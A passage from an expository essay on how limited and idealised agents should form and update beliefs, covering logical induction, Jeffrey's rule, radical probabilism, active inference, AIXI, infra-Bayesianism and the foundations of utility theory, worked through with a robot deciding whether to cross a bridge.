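Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen requirements that earlier writers had proposed for reasoning of this sort. They designed the algorithm to meet two of them, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something about sound reasoning, not just about markets. But no algorithm can meet all seventeen. One requirement is that a reasoner should approach certainty in a general claim as it sees every instance hold, one after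 another. No computable method can do this and also have consistent beliefs in the limit.

Levine suggests that AI agents could use these graded credences when dealing with each other. Two programs that can read each other's code may be able to prove that they will cooperate, but a proof search within a fixed budget only succeeds or fails. An agent may need some degree of confidence that an unfamiliar program will cooperate before any proof is available.

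### What the guarantees leave out

None of these results specifies how good the prices are on a particular day. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the market would still satisfy the criterion, because a finite run of bad prices allows only a finite profit. A theorem about the limit does not give the robot with forty addresses the answer it needs this morning. Garrabrant and colleagues state that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor, that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and that it does not select which questions are worth working on. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It shows that a finite reasoner can have a coherent standard for beliefs about unproved statements, but not how to build a reasoner that meets the standard at a useful speed.

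### Evidence that never becomes certain

Logical induction changes credences without any new observation. Jeffrey questioned conditionalisation for a different reason, namely that experience may not make the agent certain of any statement.

Suppose the robot glimpses the bridge in poor light, and its credence that the bridge is closed goes from 0.2 to 0.6. It cannot point to any statement about shapes or shadows of which it is now sure. Jeffrey's rule, the weighted average used earlier for the garbled sensor report, takes the change as given and passes it on to other beliefs:

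new cr(late) = new cr(closed) × cr(late | closed) + new cr(open) × cr(late | open)

| Credence | Before the glimpse | After the glimpse |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Late, if the bridge is closed | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Late, if the bridge is open | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Late | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The two middle rows stay fixed because the glimpse concerned only the bridge. Philosophers call this condition *rigidity*.

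The order of such updates matters. Suppose the robot also half-hears a warning from a colleague, which puts its credence in "late" at 0.7. If the warning comes after the glimpse, the robot ends with a credence of 0.69 in "closed" and 0.70 in "late". If the warning comes first, it ends with 0.60 and 0.76. The same two experiences lead to different credences because the later one resets the credence it directly affects.

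The computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to record how strongly an experience supports a statement and leave the resulting credence open, an approach known as *virtual evidence*. The glimpse raised the odds on "closed" from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of six. The warning alone favoured "late" by a factor of about 6.6. If the two experiences are independent evidence, applying both factors in either order gives credences of 0.85 for "closed" and 0.90 for "late". Richard Bradley has defended Jeffrey's rule by arguing that the same experience need not lead to the same credence in an agent that already knows more. So a robot that had already heard the warning would have a credence above 0.6 in "closed" after the glimpse.

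Rigidity, the assumption that learning something leaves credences conditional on it unchanged, can be wrong. In an example from Yablo (2026), *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Al and Betty each toss a coin, and the agent learns that at least one landed heads. If a sign reports only that much, the chance that both are heads is 1/3. If the agent instead sees one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, before a curtain hides the other, the chance is 1/2. In both cases the agent has learned that Al's or Betty's coin landed heads, and conditionalising on that statement gives 1/3. Yablo concludes that how one learns something can change credences conditional on it, and generalises Jeffrey's rule to allow for this.

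The standard answer, as with Gallow's two sensors, is that the agent has left out part of its evidence. Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with this answer, but he replies that one can nearly always make an update fit conditionalisation afterwards by including enough in the evidence, and that this gives the agent little guidance beforehand. His case therefore counts more against conditionalisation as a procedure for a limited agent to follow than as a description of an ideal one.

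### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey called his wider position *radical probabilism*. Abram Demski, whose earlier algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical sentences was a forerunner of logical induction, has developed it with limited computation in mind. He still requires an agent's credences at any one time to obey the laws of probability, at least approximately, but drops three assumptions about how they change. The agent need not become certain of what it observes or keep its conditional credences fixed, and its credences may change without a new observation.

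The betting argument for conditionalisation does not rule this out, because it requires the bookmaker to know in advance how the agent will update. Demski argues that this gap exists even for a computer program, which follows a rule, because someone can know the rule without knowing its results. An agent with limited time can know its own program completely and still be unable to tell what it will conclude after another hour of computing. Jeffrey reached his view without considering this problem, but it is Demski's main reason for holding the view.

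An agent may then make almost any single change to its credences, except raising one from exactly 0. The constraints apply to the whole sequence of its beliefs over time. These beliefs must eventually settle, for the same reason that prices in the market must, and conditionalisation does not guarantee this when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. The agent's present credence must also equal the average of the credences it expects to have later, weighted by their probabilities. In the original example, the robot expected to move to 0.53 with probability 0.34 and to 0.03 with probability 0.66 before it read its sensor. The weighted average is 0.2, its starting credence.

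Suppose instead that the robot's credence that the bridge is closed is 0.2 today, and it expects that credence to average 0.3 tomorrow. A bookmaker buys from the robot, for $0.20, a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge is closed. He also sells the robot, for $0.30, a certificate that will pay tomorrow's credence in dollars. The next day he pays out on the certificate and sells the ticket back to the robot for the same amount, so these two payments cancel and he keeps $0.10 whatever the new credence is.

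Demski also wants agents to be calibrated. If statements to which an agent assigns 80 per cent probability come true 90 per cent of the time, someone can profit in the long run by betting on them at 85 per cent. He acknowledges that this is weaker than an ordinary Dutch book, because the bettor could lose some money, but such a strategy counts as exploitation in logical induction.

Demski thinks the result matters for teaching an AI how to reason. In a classical design, a teacher's comment reaches the system as an observation, such as that certain words arrived through a microphone. What the system learns from it depends on what its prior implies about teachers and their words. If no sharp line separates observations from internal statements, a teacher can apply virtual evidence to any statement, including one about which methods to trust. For example, if a robot's owner believes that its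 shortcut for estimating journey times gives answers that are too low, the owner could supply virtual evidence of six to one for that claim, and the robot's other beliefs would adjust. Demski argues that classical settings cannot easily model feedback on such abstract matters. He has described how a teacher could give this feedback, but not a system that learns from it.

### Objections to radical probabilism

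One of Demski's readers objected that Demski was arguing against a straw man, because a careful Bayesian who sees the cloth in dim light becomes certain that a message about the cloth reached the part of the system that does the updating, not that the cloth is red. Similarly, if a neighbour calls to say that a burglar alarm is ringing, one can conditionalise on the call and allow for the neighbour's mistakes. Ordinary Bayes's rule then gives the same answer as virtual evidence.

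Demski agreed that one can describe any update this way, but asked why one has to. An agent that always updates this way has to model everything that might corrupt an incoming message. His stronger reply was that logical induction offers nothing to conditionalise on. The next day's prices are chosen to balance the pressures from all the traders, and several sets of prices may do so. One could invent a piece of evidence that would have produced the new prices, but only after working them out by other means. The reader conceded the point for logical induction but maintained the objection to Demski's everyday examples. That seems right, because the glimpse of the bridge does not force anyone to give up conditionalisation, while uncertainty about a digit of π comes much closer to doing so.

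The same reader said that Bayes's rule at least tells people how to update, and saw no practical alternative. Demski replied that logical induction also specifies an update, but that he did not yet know how to present it as a practical tool. Another reader asked what stops an agent from trusting whatever it believes next. Demski distinguishes a good process of reasoning from an interruption to it, such as a pill that changes one's beliefs, and thinks a rational agent trusts only the former. When pressed, he admitted that this does not follow from the constraints and is his own interpretation of them. This matters for his proposal about teaching, because an agent that accepts direct corrections to its reasoning needs some way to tell its teacher's corrections from an attacker's, and the constraints on betting don't provide one.

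### Computing something close to the ideal

Most practical work keeps the ideal and looks for calculations that take less computation. The first difficulty is storage. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a robot with credences about only fifty logically independent statements. There are 2⁵⁰ combinations of true and false statements, about 1.1 quadrillion, and without further assumptions the robot needs a number for almost every one. *Bayesian networks* reduce the total by recording which statements depend directly on which others. If each statement depends directly on at most one other, 99 numbers are enough: one for the first statement and two for each of the remaining 49. Even with such simplifications, exact updating often takes too much computation.

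*Variational updating* restricts the agent to a family of simple beliefs and chooses the best member of the family. In Levine's account, the agent scores each candidate belief q, after observing x, by its *free energy*:

F(q, x) = Σ q(z) × log [q(z) / p(x, z)], summed over every state z

Here p(x, z) is the probability that the agent's model gave, before the observation, to the state z and the observation x together. The same quantity can be written as

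F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ posterior) − log p(x)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from the exact posterior, and is zero only when they are the same. The last term, −log p(x), is the agent's *surprise* at the observation and does not depend on q. Minimising free energy therefore selects the allowed belief closest to the posterior by this measure. Exact conditionalisation needs p(x), which is calculated by adding up probabilities over every possible state. The first formula does not use p(x), so minimising free energy avoids this calculation.

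Suppose the robot at the bridge can hold only the credences 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Its sensor reports "closed". The model gives a joint probability of 0.18 to that report and a closed bridge, and 0.16 to that report and an open bridge. Using natural logarithms, the three credences have free energies of 1.50, 1.08 and 1.40. The robot adopts 0.5, which has the lowest free energy and is close to the exact credence of 0.53. It takes the detour, as it would have with the exact credence. The approximation would change its action only if it moved the credence below the 0.3 threshold.

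### Goals written as probabilities

*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, extends this method from belief to action. In place of a utility function, the agent has a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to receive. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. Cold is surprising relative to this distribution, so the creature puts on a coat. The agent chooses the policy π with the lowest *expected free energy*:

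ℱ(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ)

The first sum is the expected surprise of future observations, measured against the goal. The second is the information the agent expects each observation xₜ to give about the hidden state zₜ.

Minimising the first sum on its own, the expected surprise, is the same as maximising expected utility if the utility of a course of events is defined as u(τ) = Σₜ log g(xₜ). Any bounded utility over observations can take this form after adding a constant. For the robot at the bridge, let g be proportional to e raised to the utility of each result, where a clear crossing has utility 10, the detour 4 and having to turn back −10. At a credence of 0.2 that the bridge is closed, crossing has an expected surprise of about 4 and the detour about 6, so the robot crosses. The difference of 2 equals the difference between the original expected utilities, which are 6 for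 crossing and 4 for the detour.

The information term changes the agent's preferences. If the bridge were the only road and turning back were impossible, a sensor reading would be worth nothing to an expected-utility maximiser, which values information only for improving its decisions. An active-inference agent would still value the reading at about 0.18 nats (natural-logarithm units), the amount of information it provides about the bridge. Levine describes valuing information in this way as a substitute for planning far enough ahead to find out whether the information will be useful, which would take more computation. The information term also helps answer the old objection that an agent which minimises surprise should shut itself in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens. The term gives the agent a reason to leave, and the goal distribution can make the room itself surprising.

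These methods reduce the computation needed to use a model, but they still treat the exact posterior as the right answer, so they are unsuited to the digit of π. Before doing the calculation, a sensible person would give "it is a 7" a credence of 0.1. If the digit is not a 7, the exact posterior is 0, and the KL divergence from the credence of 0.1 to that posterior is infinite, which is the worst possible result.

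## When the true world is not among the hypotheses

Unlimited computing power would not help the robot that had never considered a barrier against wheeled machines. *Realisability* holds when an agent's hypotheses include the true environment and its prior gives that environment any probability above zero. Game theorists call this a *grain of truth*. A prior that gives the true environment zero probability is *misspecified*, and most theorems about what Bayesian agents will learn do not apply to agents with such a prior.

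### Why the convergence theorems need it

A Bayesian learner forecasts with a weighted average of its hypotheses. Suppose hypothesis h starts with weight π(h) and gives probability h(e) to the whole run of evidence e. The average then gives e a probability of at least π(h) × h(e), since the other hypotheses can only add to that. Taking logarithms,

learner's total surprise ≤ h's total surprise + log (1/π(h))

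where surprise is again minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), compare the hypotheses to experts whom the learner trusts more as their forecasts succeed.

If h starts with probability 1/1,000, the learner's total surprise can never exceed that of h by more than about 10 bits, where one bit is the surprise at a fair coin landing heads. When h is the true environment, no forecaster can expect to do better than h. Because the 10-bit limit covers an endless run of forecasts, the extra surprise per forecast must shrink toward zero, and the learner's forecasts must approach the true probabilities. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result, that under realisability the learner's probabilities for the whole future come to match the true ones. For an agent that acts, this covers only the policy it follows,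 so a robot that always takes the detour can stay wrong about the bridge.

If every hypothesis is false, the inequality still holds, but it only guarantees that the learner does nearly as well as its best hypothesis, which may be a poor one. Including the truth with a weight of exactly 0 does not help either. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes such a hypothesis as refuted from the beginning.

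### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

One response is to include as many hypotheses as possible. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over everything a computer program could output. It gives a string of bits x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

where |p| is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Short explanations therefore count for more, but no program that fits the data drops out. *AIXI*, an ideal agent defined by Marcus Hutter, uses a prior of this kind over environments that respond to actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the breadth of the prior by the Church–Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a computer can carry out any precisely described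 procedure. On that view, the computable hypotheses include essentially any conceivable natural environment.

The hypotheses do not include the learner. Suppose a device reads M's forecast for the next bit and then prints whichever bit has the lower probability. M never assigns the printed bit a probability above one half, so its surprise is at least one bit at every step, and the total grows without limit. But if some program of length k printed the same sequence, M's total surprise could not exceed k bits. So no program prints it. If M were computable, the device would be easy to program, so M is not computable. A world that contains AIXI, or anything able to run the same calculation, is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses. Reflective oracles, idealised devices that let equally powerful agents reason about one another, avoid this obstacle, but no computer can run them exactly either.

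Practical learners are computable, but they still cannot include the true world among their hypotheses. Brittany Gelb's essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) calls this problem *irreflexivity*, meaning that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. A hypothesis that fully described the real world would take far more, partly because the world contains the agent.

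A reader of Gelb's essay objected that learning need not involve simulating anything. Suppose a learner must find out which of two functions produces the labels on some graphs. One function gives the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can identify the right one by asking for the label of one graph in which every point is connected to every other. The reply was that such cases are contrived. A class of hypotheses broad enough to contain an exact description of the universe is very unlikely to be one that anybody can both write down and feasibly learn. This seems right for the physical world, though the objection shows that a hypothesis can be too hard to run and still be learnable.

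Demski and Garrabrant warn against concluding that AIXI assumes a computable world, because in an uncomputable one it would still predict almost as well as any computable predictor. But it would lose nearly every other guarantee. Its credences might swing back and forth for ever, its probabilities might not match frequencies, and its estimates of averages and causes might be badly wrong. The known results about the quality of its actions all assume realisability, and even then they are limited. *AIXIjs* (2017) reports that AIXI learns to predict correctly the reward its own policy will bring, but is not asymptotically optimal, so it may never discover a better policy. Demski and Garrabrant's main objection is that AIXI defines rationality using an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about.

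### Three sequences of coin flips

Gelb's simplest example of a misspecified prior is a learner that watches a coin. It assumes that the flips are independent and the coin has a fixed bias, with all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it uses Laplace's rule of succession to assign probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. In fact the flips alternate, beginning with heads.

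| Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast for heads | Next flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | tails |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | heads |
| 3 | 2 | 0.600 | tails |
| 99 | 50 | 0.505 | tails |
| 100 | 50 | 0.500 | heads |

The forecast stays near one half and slightly favours heads before every tail. More flips do not help, because the formula uses only the number of heads. The learner gives an alternating run the same probability as any other sequence with as many heads and tails. Someone who guessed the opposite of the last flip would be right on every flip after the first.

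A forecast of one half is at least calibrated here, since half the flips are heads. In Gelb's second sequence, the learner's forecasts aren't even calibrated. The sequence has one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. After seven flips the learner gives heads a probability of 0.67, and eight tails follow. After fifteen flips it gives heads 0.35, and sixteen heads follow. Its forecast keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. It favors the wrong outcome at the start of each new block, and each correction takes longer than the one before.

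In the third case, from Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism*, the coin really is random, and it is fair. The learner has two hypotheses, that heads has probability 1/3 and that it has probability 2/3, and starts with equal credence in both. Each head doubles the odds on the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the odds are 2 to the power of heads minus tails. In a hundred flips, a lead of ten heads is not unusual, and it puts the odds at 1,024 to 1. As the flips continue, tails will take an equally large lead, then heads will again, and so on without end. The learner therefore becomes almost certain of each false hypothesis in turn and never settles on either.

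### Having a prior and believing in it

A theorem says that this learner's credences will converge with probability 1, but that probability comes from the learner's own prior, which assumes the coin is biased. If the coin is fair, the true probability of convergence is 0. Philosophers dispute how much this confidence in convergence counts against Bayesian reasoning. Gordon Belot has criticised it, and *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* proposes that when new evidence fails to settle a question, this can show which priors were immodest.

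Demski distinguishes two kinds of Bayesian. A *simple* Bayesian has credences that obey the probability axioms and updates them by Bayes's rule. A *reflective* Bayesian also holds a belief that would justify this, such as that the true hypothesis is among those under consideration. The most extreme version, which Demski doubts anyone literally holds, is that the prior gives the actual frequencies of possible universes and the world is a draw from them. He calls this "multiverse frequentism" and considers it a confusion of map and territory. A prior describes an agent's opinions, and the world need not have been drawn from it.

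The simple Bayesian can recognise that both of its hypotheses about the coin may be false. It can then prefer to keep its credences at one half each, which would forecast the fair coin correctly, or, better still, to add the hypothesis "the coin is fair". Bayes's rule allows neither. A reflective Bayesian who is sure that one of its hypotheses is best has no reason to do either. Demski therefore denies that an agent can take for granted even *weak realisability*, the assumption that one of its hypotheses predicts best, whether or not that hypothesis is true. He suspects that writers forget such assumptions when they summarise technical papers for a popular audience.

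### Sets of probabilities

Adding hypotheses by hand works for a coin, but nobody can list everything that might happen in a city. *Imprecise probability* lets an agent leave part of the question open by holding a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*, instead of a single distribution. Under a common decision rule called *maximin*, the agent finds each act's lowest expected utility across the set and chooses the act for which that value is highest.

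Suppose the robot knows only that the probability that the bridge is closed is between 0.1 and 0.4. Crossing then has an expected utility between 2 and 8, and the detour has 4. The robot takes the detour if it follows maximin, although it would have crossed at any single credence below 0.3.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, motivates the approach with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. For a $100 prize, people usually value a bet on red from the second urn the same as a bet on black from it, but less than either bet on the first urn. No single probability for red explains this, because the two bets on an urn would have to be worth $100 in total, so two equally valued bets would be worth $50 each, as on the first urn. If the probability of red from the second urn can be anything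 from 0.3 to 0.7, the maximin value of each bet on it is $30, compared with $50 for each bet on the first.

Even Solomonoff's prior can be read this way. Some programs print a few bits and then nothing, so the probabilities of the possible next bits can add up to less than 1. Theorists sometimes interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) argues that total ignorance of what comes next is an equally natural interpretation, and works out expected utilities under it.

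### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, turned credal sets into a theory of learning and action in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Logical induction also works without realisability, but it produces predictions, and they wanted an agent that acts. In their theory each hypothesis is a set of distributions. A hypothesis can therefore specify one property of the world and leave the rest open, and it is true if the world has that property. The agent judges its policies by the worst case a hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Appel call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy".

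Suppose an agent's hypothesis is "every second flip is heads, and the others may be anything", and it earns a point for each flip it guesses correctly. On even-numbered flips it says "heads" and is certain to be right. On odd-numbered flips, if it always gives the same answer, the worst case is that it is always wrong. If it instead says "heads" with probability r, its worst-case chance of being right is the smaller of r and 1 − r, which is highest when r is one half. Guessing at random with equal odds therefore guarantees an average of half a point per flip on the odd-numbered flips, and three quarters of a point per flip overall.

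The learner that assumes a fixed bias has no such guarantee. Suppose every open flip lands tails, and the learner guesses whichever side it considers more likely, choosing at random when they are equal. After each tail it considers tails more likely, so it gets every guaranteed head wrong. On the open flips its forecast is exactly one half, so it guesses at random and is right half the time, which brings its average accuracy over all flips to one quarter.

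The three-quarters figure depends on Murphy not knowing the result of the agent's random draw. Kosoy and Appel did not want to assume a perfect source of randomness, so they treated the agent's choices as fixed and put the random number generator in the environment, where it may be biased or Murphy may be able to read it. If Murphy can read it, the agent can guarantee only the half of the points that come from the certain flips.

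Gelb gives an example in which an infra-Bayesian agent does better than an ordinary Bayesian against an opponent, Omega, that can predict its answers. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is "yes" with probability one half. It will ask one of them, and a correct bet wins $1.10 while a wrong one loses $1. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes that his answers have no effect on which are correct, so he expects to gain 5 cents on average from any bet. But Omega can predict both Bob's answers and the truth, and it asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right on both only a quarter of the time, so he loses about 48 cents a round on average. An infra-Bayesian agent includes in its set every way Omega might choose the question. In the worst case betting loses money, so the agent declines. Gelb calls Bob's position a Dutch book, although Bob loses on average and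 not in every round. Bob could also avoid the loss by adopting the odd hypothesis that betting makes his answers wrong.

### Updating without changing the plan

If an agent conditionalises every distribution in its set, it may abandon a plan that it had good reason to make. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, COPY or REVERSE HEADS. In COPY, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says. The agent does not know which environment it is in and assigns no probabilities to the two.

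Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and costs nothing in REVERSE HEADS, so the plan should include it. If the agent also says "tails" when the coin lands heads, the plan is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it says "heads" then, the figures are 1 and 0.25. Always saying "tails" has the better worst case. Now the coin lands heads:

| Answer, and what the agent counts | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
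|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads", counting only what can still happen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tails", counting only what can still happen | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Heads", also counting the tails branch | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails", also counting the tails branch | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows the answers are tied, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan. The infra-Bayesian rule restores that reason by recording the utility expected on branches that did not occur. Each member of the set is a weighted distribution λμ together with a number b, and it assigns a return f the value λE[f] + b, where E is the expectation under μ. After an observation, the agent keeps the part of each distribution that fits the observation, adds the expected return of the excluded part to b, and then rescales the whole set.

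An ordinary Bayesian can ignore b because, with one distribution, b adds the same amount to every remaining option. With several distributions, b can differ between them, and this can change which one is the worst case. When the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes's rule.

### What the regret bounds cover

Theorists measure learning in this setting by *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis from the start and the reward it actually gets. Kosoy's 2024 thesis studies repeated choices with no lasting state, where each option has an unknown credal set of outcomes. In one example, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights. The expected total of trips to the beach and the cinema is constant, but the split between them changes unpredictably. Kosoy proves that regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N.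 If average regret per round were 0.1 after a hundred rounds, it would shrink to about 0.01 after ten thousand.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends this to tasks that unfold over many steps and then restart, with hidden influences that may respond to everything the agent has done. For finite numbers of states and actions, they prove regret of about √T over T episodes, improving on the best earlier bound of T^(2/3). They also characterise which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at such rates. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one exists is an open question.

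Appel and Kosoy use a modest standard of comparison, the best worst-case reward. An agent that meets it may still have missed an action that would, in hindsight, have been better. They chose this standard because, for some of these problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Related results cover only prediction. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that can give several answers at once when the hypotheses allow several. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the lowest possible number of mistakes in N rounds is, up to logarithmic factors, constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, which means the learner never really improves.

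All of these bounds still require a weaker form of realisability: some hypothesis in the class must have a set that always contains the distribution nature uses. This is much easier to satisfy. For example, a program too small to describe a whole city can still correctly specify that two kinds of trip have a constant total.

### The price of caution

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, for small problems without lasting state. In the main test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward more often. In a "risky" world, pulling that lever also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability for being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent had none and planned for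 the worst case.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In dangerous worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with a good prior and far better than one with a bad prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the Bayesian. The test is also narrower than the theory's purpose, because even the Bayesian with the bad prior gave the risky world a probability of 1 per cent. The true world was therefore among its hypotheses, and only the probabilities it assigned to them were poor.

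In another of their examples, a cautious agent chooses between two levers. One pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities every round. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payout, even if the first keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct because an adversary could be making the first lever look attractive, but if there is no adversary, the agent is missing out on reward.

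Appel and Kosoy have a partial answer. Several hypotheses can be true of the same world, and an agent with low regret on all of them will do about as well as the most favourable true one allows. Suppose the coin-guessing agent also has the hypothesis "even-numbered flips are heads and odd-numbered flips are tails". If that is true, low regret requires the agent's average to rise from three quarters towards 1. Caution then substantially lowers performance only where the agent has no narrower hypothesis that fits. The lever example is such a case, because the agent's only hypothesis allows the mechanism to change every round.

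This answer makes the choice of hypotheses more important, and critics can fairly call that choice a prior under another name. Someone has to decide that the second lever's range is 0.4 to 0.8. If it is really 0.1 to 0.9, the guarantee of 0.4 is false. Making every set wide enough to be safe would reduce it to "anything may happen", which is always true but gives the agent no reason to prefer one act to another. The theory also still uses ordinary priors. Aryal and colleagues' agent has a prior over which lever pays more often, and the estimator that Appel and Kosoy use for finite classes begins with weights on its hypotheses.

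The defence is that an infra-Bayesian designer needs less knowledge than a Bayesian one. The Bayesian has to include a complete description of the true world in the prior, while the infra-Bayesian needs only a true statement about that world that is specific enough to act on. The statement does still have to be true, so the guarantee of three quarters on the coin fails if the supposedly certain flips start coming up tails.

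## Why preferences are taken to fit a utility function

The robot at the bridge started with utilities of 10 for a clear crossing, 4 for the detour and −10 for having to turn back. A sceptic can ask where these numbers come from, and why an agent should go by their average instead of, say, the worst case. The usual answer derives the utilities from preferences, which need no numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known derivation in 1944.

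### Four axioms and a scale

Their theorem concerns *lotteries*, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, lists four axioms about an agent's preferences between lotteries:

1. *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
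3. *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
4. *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when both gambles otherwise yield the same C.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility.

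The proof assigns each outcome a utility by comparing it with the best and worst outcomes. For the robot, a clear crossing is best and turning back is worst, and we can set their utilities at 10 and −10. To find the detour's utility, we give the robot a choice between taking the detour and trying a bridge that is open with probability p, where it must turn back if the bridge is closed. It prefers the bridge when p is 1 and the detour when p is 0. The axioms guarantee a single value of p in between at which it is indifferent. If that value is 0.7, the detour's utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

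Independence then explains why the robot ranks lotteries by their average utility. One lottery might give a 0.5 chance of the detour, a 0.3 chance of a clear crossing and a 0.2 chance of turning back. The robot is indifferent between the detour and a 0.7 chance of a clear crossing, so by independence it will accept one in place of the other inside the lottery. The total chance of a clear crossing is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.65, and otherwise the robot turns back. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and the robot prefers whichever lottery has the larger chance. On its scale, a chance of 0.65 is worth 3, which is also the average of the three utilities weighted by their probabilities.

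The endpoints 10 and −10 were arbitrary. With 100 and 0 instead, the detour would have a utility of 70 and the robot would make all the same choices, so it is meaningless to say that a clear crossing is two and a half times as good as the detour. The utilities also reflect the robot's attitude to risk. A robot more averse to the risk of turning back might be indifferent only at p = 0.9, which would put the detour at 8 on the original scale.

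### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's probabilities can be objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, but the robot has only its own credence that the bridge is closed. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both credences and utilities from an agent's preferences between *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world.

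Suppose the robot can choose between winning a prize if the bridge is open and winning the same prize if it is closed. If it would rather bet on "open", it presumably considers "open" more likely. To get a number, we can compare this bet with bets on long runs of fair coin tosses. If the robot is indifferent between betting on "open" and betting on a set containing 80 per cent of the possible runs, its credence in "open" is 0.8. Savage had to assume that events can be divided finely enough for these comparisons. He also needed the *sure-thing principle*, his counterpart of independence: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, the preference between them depends only on the other states.

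The forum essay *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* recommends Savage's approach because Cox's theorem and Dutch book arguments assume more.

The price is an assumption that the prize is worth the same to the robot in every state. If money is more useful when the bridge is closed, because it pays for a ferry, the robot may bet on "closed" out of need and not belief. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's axioms do not imply this assumption, and that without it infinitely many priors fit the same preferences. Here are two that fit the robot's:

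| Credence that the bridge is closed | Utility of crossing (open, closed) | Utility of the detour (open, closed) | Expected utility of crossing | Expected utility of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10, −10 | 4, 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 16, −4 | 6.4, 1.6 | 6 | 4 |

The second row multiplies every utility by 1.6 when the bridge is open and by 0.4 when it is closed, which exactly offsets the change in credence. Each possible act therefore has the same expected utility in both rows, so the robot's choices cannot show whether its credence is 0.2 or 0.5.

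Savage's proof also uses acts that have the same outcome in every state, including one that produces a clear crossing even when the bridge is closed. A later theorem by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker avoids such acts by having the agent rank statements instead.

### Wald's complete class theorem

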